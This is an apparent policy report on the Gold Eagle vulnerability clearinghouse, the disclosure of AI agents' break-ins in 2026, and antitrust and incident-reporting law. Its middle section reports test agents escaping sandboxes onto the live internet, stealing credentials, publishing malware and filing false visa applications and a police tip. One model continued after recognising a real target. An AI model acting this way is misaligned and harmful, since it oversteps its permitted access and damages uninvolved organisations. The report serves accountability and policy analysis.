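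CISA described a different order in August. Gold Eagle would first receive, check and deduplicate large numbers of AI-assisted reports, and qualifying reports would then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. People who found individual flaws could still report them directly through VINCE. These accounts don't specify what a developer must submit to Gold Eagle or how much checking it must do first.

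Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by making the library fail as the report describes. Gold Eagle must then recognise that the two reports concern the same mistake, which can be difficult because one developer may describe the crash and the other the faulty line of code.

It is unclear from the published accounts whether the two developers would learn that they had found the same flaw, or which would get the credit. If they did, each would know a little more about what its competitor's model can do. The duplicate is also useful to the clearinghouse. If two models found a flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model can probably find it too, so Gold Eagle should give it a higher priority.

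A team of engineers from industry and government ranks the flaws and helps repair them, according to officials who briefed reporters in July. The officials did not publish a scoring rule. CISA encourages federal agencies to deal first with flaws that pose a demonstrable risk and that attackers can exploit, and Gold Eagle might apply the same test. Under that test, the image library would rank high if many power companies used it and the developers had supplied a working attack.

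The library's maintainers now receive the report, and everyone involved keeps it secret while the maintainers write a fix. CISA normally aims to publish at the same time as the software's maker and the finder, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. Mayer Brown notes that the Gold Eagle announcement does not specify what commitments software companies make to write fixes, or how long the programme's members keep a finding to themselves. It is unclear whether the government's engineers can publish a fix on their own if the two volunteers who maintain the image library are on holiday.

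A repair protects people only after they install it. Xinyang Ge of Anthropic reported a serious flaw in Linux that lets an attacker take over certain servers remotely. The kernel's developers released a four-line repair in mid-October, but Ubuntu and Red Hat, which package Linux for their users, still listed their versions as vulnerable on 31 October. Security researcher Marcus Hutchins counted about 2.1 million servers that accept the type of connection involved and saw signs that attackers were looking for them.

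Gold Eagle is supposed to shorten this last stage by sending repairs and advice to infrastructure operators. But Mayer Brown found no explanation of which operators would receive the findings, or whether a software company in the programme could warn customers outside it. A bank in Gold Eagle might repair its systems a week before a hospital that isn't in the programme, and the hospital would then learn of the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

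According to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026), CISA replaced VINCE, the system behind this path, on 17 September with VINCE-NT, a version it hosts itself. Since 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use VINCE-NT. People can still report flaws to the centre at Carnegie Mellon through VINCE, so the two developers in the example could send the same flaw to different offices.

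### Whether model vulnerabilities are in scope

The executive order describes a clearinghouse for "software vulnerabilities". CISA uses "AI-enabled" to describe reports that people produce with the help of AI, and the flaws may be in any program. None of the official descriptions mentions jailbreaks or other weaknesses in a model's safeguards. Model vulnerabilities therefore appear to be outside Gold Eagle's scope, although the order's description doesn't expressly exclude them.

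The weaknesses that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent in 2025 were partly ordinary software errors, of a kind Gold Eagle could probably handle. It could do much less about a disguised question that gets a model to explain how to make a poison, because the problem is how the model learned to respond. There may be no faulty code to repair and no finished patch to distribute.

Gold Eagle does not cover incidents either. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to report an attack in progress through existing incident-reporting channels. An AI developer whose agent broke into another company's network would therefore not report the break-in to Gold Eagle, though it might report a software flaw the agent used.

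A developer that reports a flaw in someone else's software admits nothing about its own model and may gain good publicity. If that publicity is worth more than its engineers' time, the developer will report the flaw even if its competitors never report anything. Participation in Gold Eagle is therefore weak evidence that the same companies would tell each other about jailbreaks that work on their own models.

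Such reports reveal how good a model is at finding flaws, but that does not seem to deter developers much. OpenAI published the results of its Linux search, even though developers might worry about revealing such ability after the government forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline only a month before the launch.

Sometimes the flawed software comes from another AI developer. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in Microsoft's Windows, Microsoft has to repair it and explain it to customers. Gold Eagle would then pass a report between competitors, but the report would be about an operating system, not an AI model.

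Software makers have more reason to hesitate about reporting their own flaws. According to Shane Barney, a former federal security official quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, the government had said little about how it would protect companies that come forward. They may be especially reluctant to report a flaw before they have a fix. Barney wants the law to protect companies that report themselves in good faith.

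For now, Gold Eagle relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which offers some protection from lawsuits and regulators. When Gold Eagle launched, the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A senior official told The Record that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without renewal (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). The law firm Wiley Rein suggested participants could also protect themselves through contracts.

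### The criticisms of August 2026

A month after the launch, several security experts told Cybersecurity Dive they doubted that Gold Eagle, as a voluntary programme, could do much to coordinate scanning. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, said this "only works on the people inside the tent", because researchers elsewhere will continue to scan what they like and report directly to maintainers. She thought it more realistic to stop government agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

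The critics also objected that Gold Eagle overlaps with existing programmes, which include Akrites, Athena, and IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, saw "no need for the government to step in". He pointed out that Congress had given CISA the job of spreading warnings about flaws, and he wanted the administration to restore the staff and partnerships that CISA had lost. CISA replied in its fact sheet that it was helping to run Gold Eagle, and that the clearinghouse supplements the work of companies and other security groups and does not replace it. This answers the fear that Gold Eagle will push the private programmes aside, but it doesn't explain why someone who finds a flaw should report it to one more office.

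Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expected most people to take flaws first to the software's maker and to use Gold Eagle for those that need national coordination. He thought the government could help by telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. Lorenc's company runs Athena, so he has an interest in keeping the government's role limited. But the Linux case supports his view, because the slow part was getting a finished fix to the people who needed it.

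The choice of the Treasury to manage Gold Eagle puzzled some experts. It may have been chosen because banks were early users of Mythos. Moussouris argued that people who find flaws and software makers have trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury lacks both the experience and the contacts.

The most practical objection was perhaps the shortage of staff. Moussouris said that CERT didn't have the money for enough analysts, so reports might wait for weeks or months. Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute answered that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank reports before they reached CERT. This could shorten the queue for analysts, but it would do little for the volunteers who maintain the image library, because they still have to understand each flaw and check that the repair doesn't break anything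 else. The promised team of government and industry engineers could help them, but officials did not say how large it was.

A central collection of unrepaired flaws also attracts thieves. Moussouris asked why anyone would attack more than a thousand software projects if they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". In July, a senior official said that the administrators were still building a system to share details of the flaws without leaks. The administration had not specified how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

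Information can leak without any theft. In October, details of a serious flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early, and someone sent a batch of Linux flaws to a public mailing list instead of the private one. Neither leak involved Gold Eagle, but they show how easily secrecy fails. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reported that after the php2shell leak, a researcher published a reconstruction of the flaw before a fix existed, and attackers began trying to exploit the flaw before most administrators knew about it.

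The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. If Gold Eagle told 50 organisations about the flaw in the image library, and each had a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. The clearinghouse would have to weigh this against the benefit of letting more organisations prepare.

The secrecy about participants makes that risk hard to assess. A maintainer deciding whether to cooperate cannot tell how many organisations will see an unrepaired flaw, or whether they include a competitor. The White House described the participants to Gold only as open-source partners and American infrastructure companies. Naming all of them might help attackers choose targets, but that is a weaker reason to withhold the AI developers' names, which attackers can easily guess.

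The White House (2026) said in its July announcement that Gold Eagle had already begun to receive and rank flaws. By early September, the government had not published a list of participants or any count of flaws received, duplicates removed or resulting repairs, so Gold Eagle's effect cannot yet be judged. Moussouris had recommended recording a baseline at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The baseline would need to include how long repairs took before July 2026, because a count of reports would not show whether repairs had become faster.

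## How AI developers disclosed their agents' break-ins in 2026

Gold Eagle handles flaws in ordinary software and leaves incidents to other channels. In 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents they were testing or training had broken into other organisations' computers or misused those organisations' websites.

Many of these incidents began in cybersecurity tests, in which the developer asks a model to break into a mock target with some safeguards switched off. In several tests, agents reached the real internet and attacked real organisations while looking for the answer.

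The table lists when each event happened, when the developer discovered it, and when the developer told the people affected and the public. Where only the month is available, the table shows the delay as a range from the shortest possible to the longest. A dash means the date is missing.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Delay from event to disclosure |
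|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 8–10 days |
| Anthropic, first three organisations | April onwards | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Anthropic, fourth organisation | January | August | — | September | 213–272 days |
| Meta | — | — | — | 5 August | — |
| Google | May | — | — | September | 93–152 days |
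| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | June | — | September | — | 63–121 days to notice |
| Anthropic and the State Department | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October | 131–161 days (May), 39–69 days (August) |
| Anthropic and Philadelphia police | — | — | — | By 9 October | — |

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, was the victim of the break-in and the first to announce it, on 16 July, three days after it ended. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also reported the break-in to law enforcement.

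OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. That day OpenAI told Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents were probably responsible, and it told the public on 21 July.

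OpenAI acted quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier signs. OpenAI writes in its later technical report that around 26 May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, another alert led responders to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The next day it reported a flaw in the software to the maker, and on 7 July it resumed testing, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

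OpenAI reported another company's software flaw within a day, but the public did not learn until 21 July that OpenAI's own agents had been escaping. This difference fits the incentives described earlier, since a software flaw mainly embarrasses the company that made the software. But OpenAI's senior responders may also not have understood the problem. According to the report, they did not yet see the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

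*Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the first public accounts of the incident, a long report from the victim and a short update from OpenAI on 28 July. The update did include an important admission that OpenAI's models had also used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI was still notifying the owners of those services, so the date in the table applies only to Hugging Face.

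OpenAI stopped the test, shut down the research models involved and worked with the software's maker on patches. It also gave Hugging Face access to its cybersecurity models for defence. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials. The break-in had started on a Saturday, and the company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### Anthropic's search of its records

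OpenAI's disclosure led at least one competitor to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests the day the review began, and by the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 test runs.

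Each of the three incidents involved a different model. Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after identifying the company as real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, one of which belonged to a security firm. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic at first reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, and they might never have found out without the search.

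This is the clearest evidence in 2026 that one developer's disclosure helped another find a problem. But Anthropic learned of the disclosure from a public post, and its account mentions no private warning from OpenAI or the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's agreement has no separate category for incidents, and members might not have thought to use the agreement for one.

Anthropic needed to know only that agents in a supposedly sealed OpenAI test might have reached real systems. OpenAI could have told its competitors this in one sentence without revealing a method of attack. Anthropic didn't need the technical details, because OpenAI's agents had exploited an unknown flaw, while its own had used an internet connection that should not have been there.

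Anthropic identified its incidents three days after OpenAI's announcement. If OpenAI had warned it on 27 June, when responders traced the suspicious activity to a test, Anthropic might have found any incidents up to then by 30 June, 24 days sooner. Anthropic could then have stopped its tests, and the victims could have secured their systems earlier.

Most of Anthropic's delay in disclosing the incidents came before anyone at the company knew about them. The earliest happened in April. Even if it happened on the last day of the month, Anthropic discovered it 85 days later and disclosed it 6 days after that, so at least 93 per cent of the delay came before discovery.

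According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic's first search also overlooked a separate batch of transcripts. The company found them in August while preparing material for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the incidents. They recorded a fourth break-in, carried out in January by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic later used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

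On 4 August, UK AISI, a government tester, reported another incident, in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of UK AISI's tests. In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). UK AISI therefore had to admit a problem with its own test as well as with a developer's model.

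Anthropic's first post also shows why disclosing second can be easier. The company praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then listed how its own incidents differed. Anthropic had found them itself, its models had not exploited an unknown flaw to get out, and its newest model had stopped. These differences are relevant, but they also make Anthropic look better than its competitor. Once one company has admitted an incident, others can admit theirs with less embarrassment, which gives every company a reason to wait for someone else to start. OpenAI may have had little choice about going first, because Hugging Face already had evidence that pointed to OpenAI.

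### Irregular and its other clients

Anthropic's four break-ins all happened in environments that the contractor Irregular had built to test models' hacking ability. Irregular was also involved in Meta's and Google's cases. A contractor like this can become a broker without anyone planning it, because when its staff find a mistake in one client's tests, they can check every other client's tests for it.

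Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular began its own investigation. Meta made its disclosure nine days later, on 5 August. The timing is equally consistent with a warning from Irregular and with a response to Anthropic's public post of 30 July. In that post, Anthropic named Irregular and urged other developers to check their tests, which gave Irregular's other clients good reason to look. It is unclear whether Irregular had already warned Meta or Google.

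Google confirmed its May event only in September, at least 33 days after Anthropic's post. If anyone warned Google in July, the warning did not lead to prompt public disclosure. Google may still have fixed its tests quickly and told those affected privately.

The case is also relevant to the proposal to bar evaluators placed inside one AI company from working at another at the same time, because a contractor with only one client has no other clients to warn. Contracts could solve part of the problem by requiring contractors to tell every client about a fault in a shared test environment while keeping each client's test results secret.

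### Break-ins and false filings involving governments

TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* reports that OpenAI's models also broke into government websites in Australia and the United States. The Australian break-in involved the Medicare portal and happened in June, but OpenAI didn't report it to the government until September. By then, OpenAI had already learned from the Hugging Face case that its agents could attack outside systems during tests.

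Anthropic next admitted that a model under test had filled out false applications on the State Department's public visa form, one in May and 19 in August. The model had not broken into anything. The department processed none of the applications, and an official said nobody had compromised its systems. Police in Philadelphia also said they had received a false tip about a homicide from an Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports both incidents.

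Anthropic discovered the government incidents in late September and told the State Department on 8 October, roughly 8 to 17 days later, compared with 3 days for the companies in July. Anthropic may have wanted to check the facts first, or may have considered the visa forms less urgent than a break-in because nobody had lost any data. But the department would have wanted to know quickly whether other false applications were still in the queue.

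Anthropic published a report late on 9 October that confirmed the Philadelphia case but gave no details about the other government agencies. The public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official.

In the cases with known dates, the disclosures had different causes. OpenAI responded to its own alert and to evidence from a victim. Anthropic searched for incidents in July because of a competitor's disclosure, and found its fourth while preparing for an outside review. UK AISI disclosed the incident in its own test. CNA reports that companies disclosed some other breakouts only after independent researchers had found them, often weeks or months after they happened.

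### The White House demand

The visa applications prompted the first action by the White House Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that President Trump had recently created to coordinate AI policy. On 9 October its leaders demanded that AI companies "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. They also told Anthropic to be fully open with the public and everyone affected, and to help any Americans it had harmed. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the directive as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

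The leaders wrote that reporting was "not optional" and called it a "critical national security obligation". But they cited no statute, only a memorandum of understanding that the companies had signed with the administration. Curi and colleagues point out that the statement set out no penalties or means of enforcement. Its legal force is therefore unclear. The government can still pressure a company that ignores the demand, as Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Defense Department showed.

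The demand also didn't specify how soon "immediately" was or define an incident, so it's unclear whether a company has to report an agent that tries to reach an outside system and fails. The leaders expected the companies to tell the people affected and the public, but said nothing about warning other AI developers separately.

When members of the Force met on 12 November, Emil Michael, the Defense Department's technology chief, described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information, though CNA's account of the meeting mentions no finished standard. The members also discussed how to encourage banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, since a 2015 law that protects such sharing was due to expire in December.

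### Reporting under California law

California already had a more definite rule, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which passed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. A large developer that fails to report can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

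The definition is narrow, however. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law sets the threshold for such a risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring counts only if it does so in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and not during a test designed to provoke deception.

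The false visa applications almost certainly fall outside this definition. The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. The agents got round OpenAI's controls, but no injuries were reported, and lawyers could argue over whether the behaviour was deceptive or whether the test was designed to provoke it. The law would probably not have covered most of the incidents in the table, although several were clearly worth reporting to other developers.

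Where the exact dates are known, the 15-day limit would not have forced the companies to act faster. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within two days of the alert, and Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents within six days of finding them. Two other disclosures, both by Anthropic, might have missed the deadline. Anthropic discovered its fourth break-in in August and disclosed it in September, and it told the State Department about the visa applications between 8 and 17 days after discovering them.

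The Californian law also exempts reports from public records requests, and the state is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Confidentiality protects company secrets and may make developers more willing to give details. But the law does not require a developer to tell its competitors or the victims. If OpenAI had told only a state office about the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic might not have searched its records in July.

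The White House demand is broader than California's requirement, since it applies to incidents generally and requires companies to inform those affected. It is also less definite, because California specifies a deadline, a recipient and a fine. Neither guarantees that another developer will receive a usable warning in time.

### Whether compulsory reporting makes companies more candid

A legal duty to report incidents can help a company that is willing to disclose one but doesn't want to be the only company doing so. If every developer must report the same kind of incident, a single report looks less like an admission of unusual failure. The duty also makes it harder for managers to delay until they find the most flattering explanation.

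Suppose a company loses 3 points by reporting an incident and 10 if someone else exposes it. If the company knows about the incident, it does better to report it when the chance of exposure is above 30 per cent. A fine of 20 points for concealing a known incident would raise the loss from exposure to 30 points and lower that threshold to 10 per cent. But the fine may also discourage companies from looking for incidents, since it applies only to those they know about.

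But a company that never searched its records has not concealed a known incident, so it still loses only 10 if an incident is exposed. At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, it expects to lose 2 by not searching and 3 by finding an incident and reporting it. Without the duty to report, it could have searched, fixed the problem quietly and still expected to lose only 2. The duty makes the company report any incident it finds, but it also gives the company a reason not to search.

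This problem matters because the long delays in 2026 came mostly before the break-ins were discovered. A law could require developers to monitor their tests and keep searchable records. It could also treat companies more leniently if they find and report their own mistakes, as airlines do with staff who report theirs. If this leniency reduced the loss from reporting to 1 point, the company in the example would do better to look for break-ins.

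The White House gave developers little reason to expect leniency. The Force's leaders responded to Anthropic's report of its own incidents by calling the company's use of government systems "fraudulent", and they warned the industry that they would not tolerate late notice or inadequate repairs. One co-chair, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies. The officials had good reason to be angry about false filings, but another company might decide to consult its lawyers before disclosing an incident.

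The Frontier Model Forum warns that defining an incident too broadly would bury serious reports among trivial ones. This concern is reasonable, since Anthropic's initial scan alone flagged 9.2 million transcripts for a closer look. The Forum also acknowledges that with vague definitions, each company would decide for itself what counts as an incident, and nobody could compare their reports.

The Forum's argument against short deadlines is weaker in these cases because even incomplete accounts were useful to other companies. OpenAI published preliminary findings a day after it connected its agents to the break-in. A week later it had to clarify that a "pre-release" model in the first account was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. Anthropic's first search missed an incident. Still, OpenAI's account prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic's account gave other clients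 of Irregular reason to check. A rule could require a short notice within days and allow much longer for the full explanation.

Anthropic has also been candid in voluntarily disclosing other kinds of failure. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company says it discloses such failures partly so that other developers will check for them. But a company that reports voluntarily can choose what to leave out, and the article notes that Anthropic redacted one incident even though Claude had reviewed it and thought the company could publish it in some form.

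The 2026 cases support requiring companies to give short, early notice of serious incidents, but only if the law also requires them to monitor their agents and does not punish them for reporting what they find. In Anthropic's July cases, the people affected had already gone weeks or months without knowing about the incidents, and with a deadline alone they would have found out at most a few days sooner.

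### The US–China incident channel

Warnings may also have to cross borders, since agents can attack systems in any country. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents. The channel connects the two governments, and it is unclear whether AI companies take part. If they don't, a developer's warning would have to go through both governments to reach a competitor in the other country. OpenAI's announcement of 21 July was public, and Chinese developers could read it as soon as Anthropic could, so the channel would help them most with incidents that companies do not make public.

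## What antitrust and liability law lets competitors share

In 2026 developers learned about each other's escaping agents mainly from public posts. A private warning would often be quicker, but it raises an antitrust question that a public one mostly avoids, because the law restricts what competitors may arrange among themselves. Lawyers also have to consider who might later use an admission against the company.

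### Agreements and exchanges of information

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so American courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering arguments that the agreement did some good. These include agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit what they sell.

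Courts judge most other agreements by their effects, under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition in some market. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by improving a product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less restrictive way.

An exchange of information can be evidence of a secret agreement on prices, but it can also be unlawful without one. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes had told each other, on request, what they had last charged or quoted particular customers. The Supreme Court found this illegal because it kept prices stable. The Court later clarified, in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), that such exchanges are not unlawful per se, since they can also make a market work better.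 Courts worry most when there are few sellers and the information is current, private and specific to one company. There are few frontier AI developers, so what they exchange matters more.

Sharing information about prices, customers or release plans is dangerous under antitrust law because it makes it safer for competitors to compete less. A company that knows its competitor will raise prices in March can raise its own without fear of losing customers. If Anthropic knew that OpenAI would release nothing before June, it could take longer over its next model. Customers would then wait longer for a better product, even though neither company had promised the other anything.

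Anyone harmed by an antitrust violation can sue for three times the loss. If ten million subscribers each lost $5 a month in value for six months because their AI products improved too slowly, the loss would be $300 million and the award $900 million. A company's lawyers may therefore advise against an exchange that is probably lawful, especially if a competitor would benefit most.

### The 2014 statement

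Similar advice once discouraged companies from sharing warnings about hackers. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, responded with a joint statement that antitrust should not be "a roadblock to legitimate cybersecurity information sharing". They said they would apply the rule of reason and expected few problems, because a technical description of an attack reveals little about prices or business plans and helps everyone protect their networks.

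The statement gives two federal agencies' view of the law. It doesn't bind courts or protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, as Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out. The agencies do not appear to have withdrawn it, but in December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, complained that the agencies had not replaced those guidelines.

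The agencies have since asked for public comments on new guidelines. The institute wants these to include safe harbours for AI safety and cybersecurity work, and several others, including the research organisation RAND, asked for guidance on AI. By the summer of 2026 the agencies had issued none. A company can ask either agency for an opinion on a specific plan, but the answer often takes months, which is too long for a warning about a jailbreak.

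### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress gave companies firmer protection in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, the law Gold Eagle relies on. The Act covers cyber threat indicators, details needed to identify or describe a threat, such as the address of an attacker's server or a method of defeating a security control. It also covers defensive measures, such as a filter that detects a malicious file.

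Under the Act, companies do not violate antitrust law if they exchange this information for a cybersecurity purpose or help each other deal with a threat. Price-fixing and dividing up markets remain illegal. The Act also bars lawsuits against a company for sharing or receiving the information, provided the company follows the Act's rules, which include removing personal data it knows are unrelated to the threat. When a company shares information with the federal government under the Act, regulators may not use it to take action against the company's lawful activities, although they may draw on it when writing cybersecurity rules.

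The immunity covers only the act of sharing. If a company warns a competitor about a weakness that has already exposed customers' data, those customers can still sue over the exposure, though not over the warning.

The Act originally ran for ten years. It lapsed during the government shutdown of autumn 2025 and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). President Trump signed the latest extension on 2 September, as part of a temporary funding law described in Steptoe's *The Topline* (2026). At the start of December 2026 the Act was in force, but it would expire on 11 December unless Congress extended it again. Information shared before a lapse stays protected.

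The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. In November, 35 business associations urged Congress to keep the extension, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

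### Whether the Act covers a jailbreak

The Act's definition of a security vulnerability does not seem to cover a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make poison gas. The Act defines a vulnerability as an attribute of hardware, software, a process or a procedure that could help someone defeat a security control, and it defines a security control as one that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. The filter that blocks poison gas instructions protects people, not computers, and someone who gets past it has not stolen data or damaged a system.

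Other jailbreaks fit the definition much better. If hidden text on a web page makes an AI agent send its user's passwords to a stranger, the attacker has breached the confidentiality of information in the ordinary sense. A jailbreak that makes a model write ransomware is a harder case, because the ransomware threatens other people's computers but the jailbreak only helped produce it.

A developer could argue that every jailbreak violates a model's integrity, since it makes the model do what its operator forbade, but no court appears to have decided the point. The Act also does not treat an action as a cybersecurity threat if it only violates consumer terms of service, and a company might struggle to show that asking a chatbot a forbidden question does more than that.

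Just Security concludes that the Act does not cover the new risks from AI. The sponsors of a proposed exemption agree in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. Both were arguing for a new law, but the Act's wording supports them, at least for jailbreaks concerning chemical and biological weapons. The House defence bill would add a definition of AI to the Act and address AI used for cybersecurity, but these changes would not clearly fill this gap.

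If the Act doesn't cover a jailbreak, sharing it isn't automatically illegal. Ordinary antitrust law applies, and the company loses its immunity from other lawsuits over the sharing.

### A list of jailbreaks, a launch date and a joint delay

Suppose Anthropic sends OpenAI and Google a list of 200 jailbreaks that worked on Claude. The list contains no prices, customer information or business plans. Each recipient can use it to improve its product, and neither has less reason to compete. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the exchange would probably be lawful even without an exemption. The companies should still remove customer names from any records they share. They should also be careful about agreeing on which questions their models will refuse to answer, because users choose between models partly on that basis.

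Suppose OpenAI sends Anthropic an unreleased model's test scores and launch date. Scores on biological weapons tests can help Anthropic see which safeguards its own next model needs. Scores on programming tests mainly show how strong the competing product will be, and the launch date reveals how long Anthropic has to respond. Sharing that competitive information makes the exchange much riskier, though a court would probably still weigh its effects unless it was part of an agreement to limit competition. OpenAI could reduce the risk by sending only the weapons scores, waiting until the model is on sale, or giving the full results to a broker that passes on only the safety findings. Coordinated disclosure requires competitors to share the date on which they will publish a flaw, but that date need not reveal when anyone will release a product.

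In the third case, several developers find that the same jailbreak works on all their new models, and they agree not to release any of them until every developer has fixed the problem. This is an agreement between competitors to keep products off the market. Just Security favours such cooperation but concedes that a court could treat the agreement as a limit on output and hold it illegal per se.

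Even under the rule of reason, safety would be a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Supreme Court ruled that companies cannot defend a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The developers have a somewhat better argument, since they would be delaying a specific product with a known flaw, but the case leaves little room for it.

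Sharing a list of jailbreaks with competitors leaves each company free to decide what to do and helps it compete. Sharing a launch date also leaves them free, but removes some of the uncertainty that would have made them hurry. An agreement to delay removes that freedom. A company that receives the list may lawfully postpone its own release if it makes that decision alone. But if three companies postpone their releases in the week after a shared warning, a plaintiff will ask whether they also discussed the delay.

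Antitrust law creates a problem for safety because it is strictest about agreements to delay, which companies are least able to do separately. Companies can fix most jailbreaks without each other's consent, but a company that delays alone may lose customers to those that don't.

### The request for a waiver

Dario Amodei acknowledged the problem in his 12 September essay on slowing down AI development. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wrote that the government should mediate discussions between companies or at least enable them. The government would not need to take part, but it would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

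Two days later, Sam Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation. His colleague Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver to cover the companies' work on a standards body. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the legal risk depends on what the companies do together. Competitors in many industries write technical standards together, and courts usually judge this work by its effect on competition. An agreement to slow down development is much more likely to be illegal.

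A waiver from the executive branch may also offer only limited protection, because the Justice Department can promise not to prosecute but can't stop customers from suing. Informal encouragement from officials offers even less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known and approved of their scheme to buy up surplus petrol. The Supreme Court held that only approval in the form Congress had laid down would have protected them. The same reasoning could apply to the White House's suggestion that AI companies agree on standards among themselves. The AI companies need an act of Congress for reliable protection.

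### Buist v. Anthropic

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying U.S. subscribers. They allege that the four companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which made subscriptions less valuable. They seek triple damages and an order to stop the conduct.

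The plaintiffs argue that Amodei's essay was an offer and that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis accepted it the same day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, points out that the plaintiffs rely entirely on public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety fears are false.

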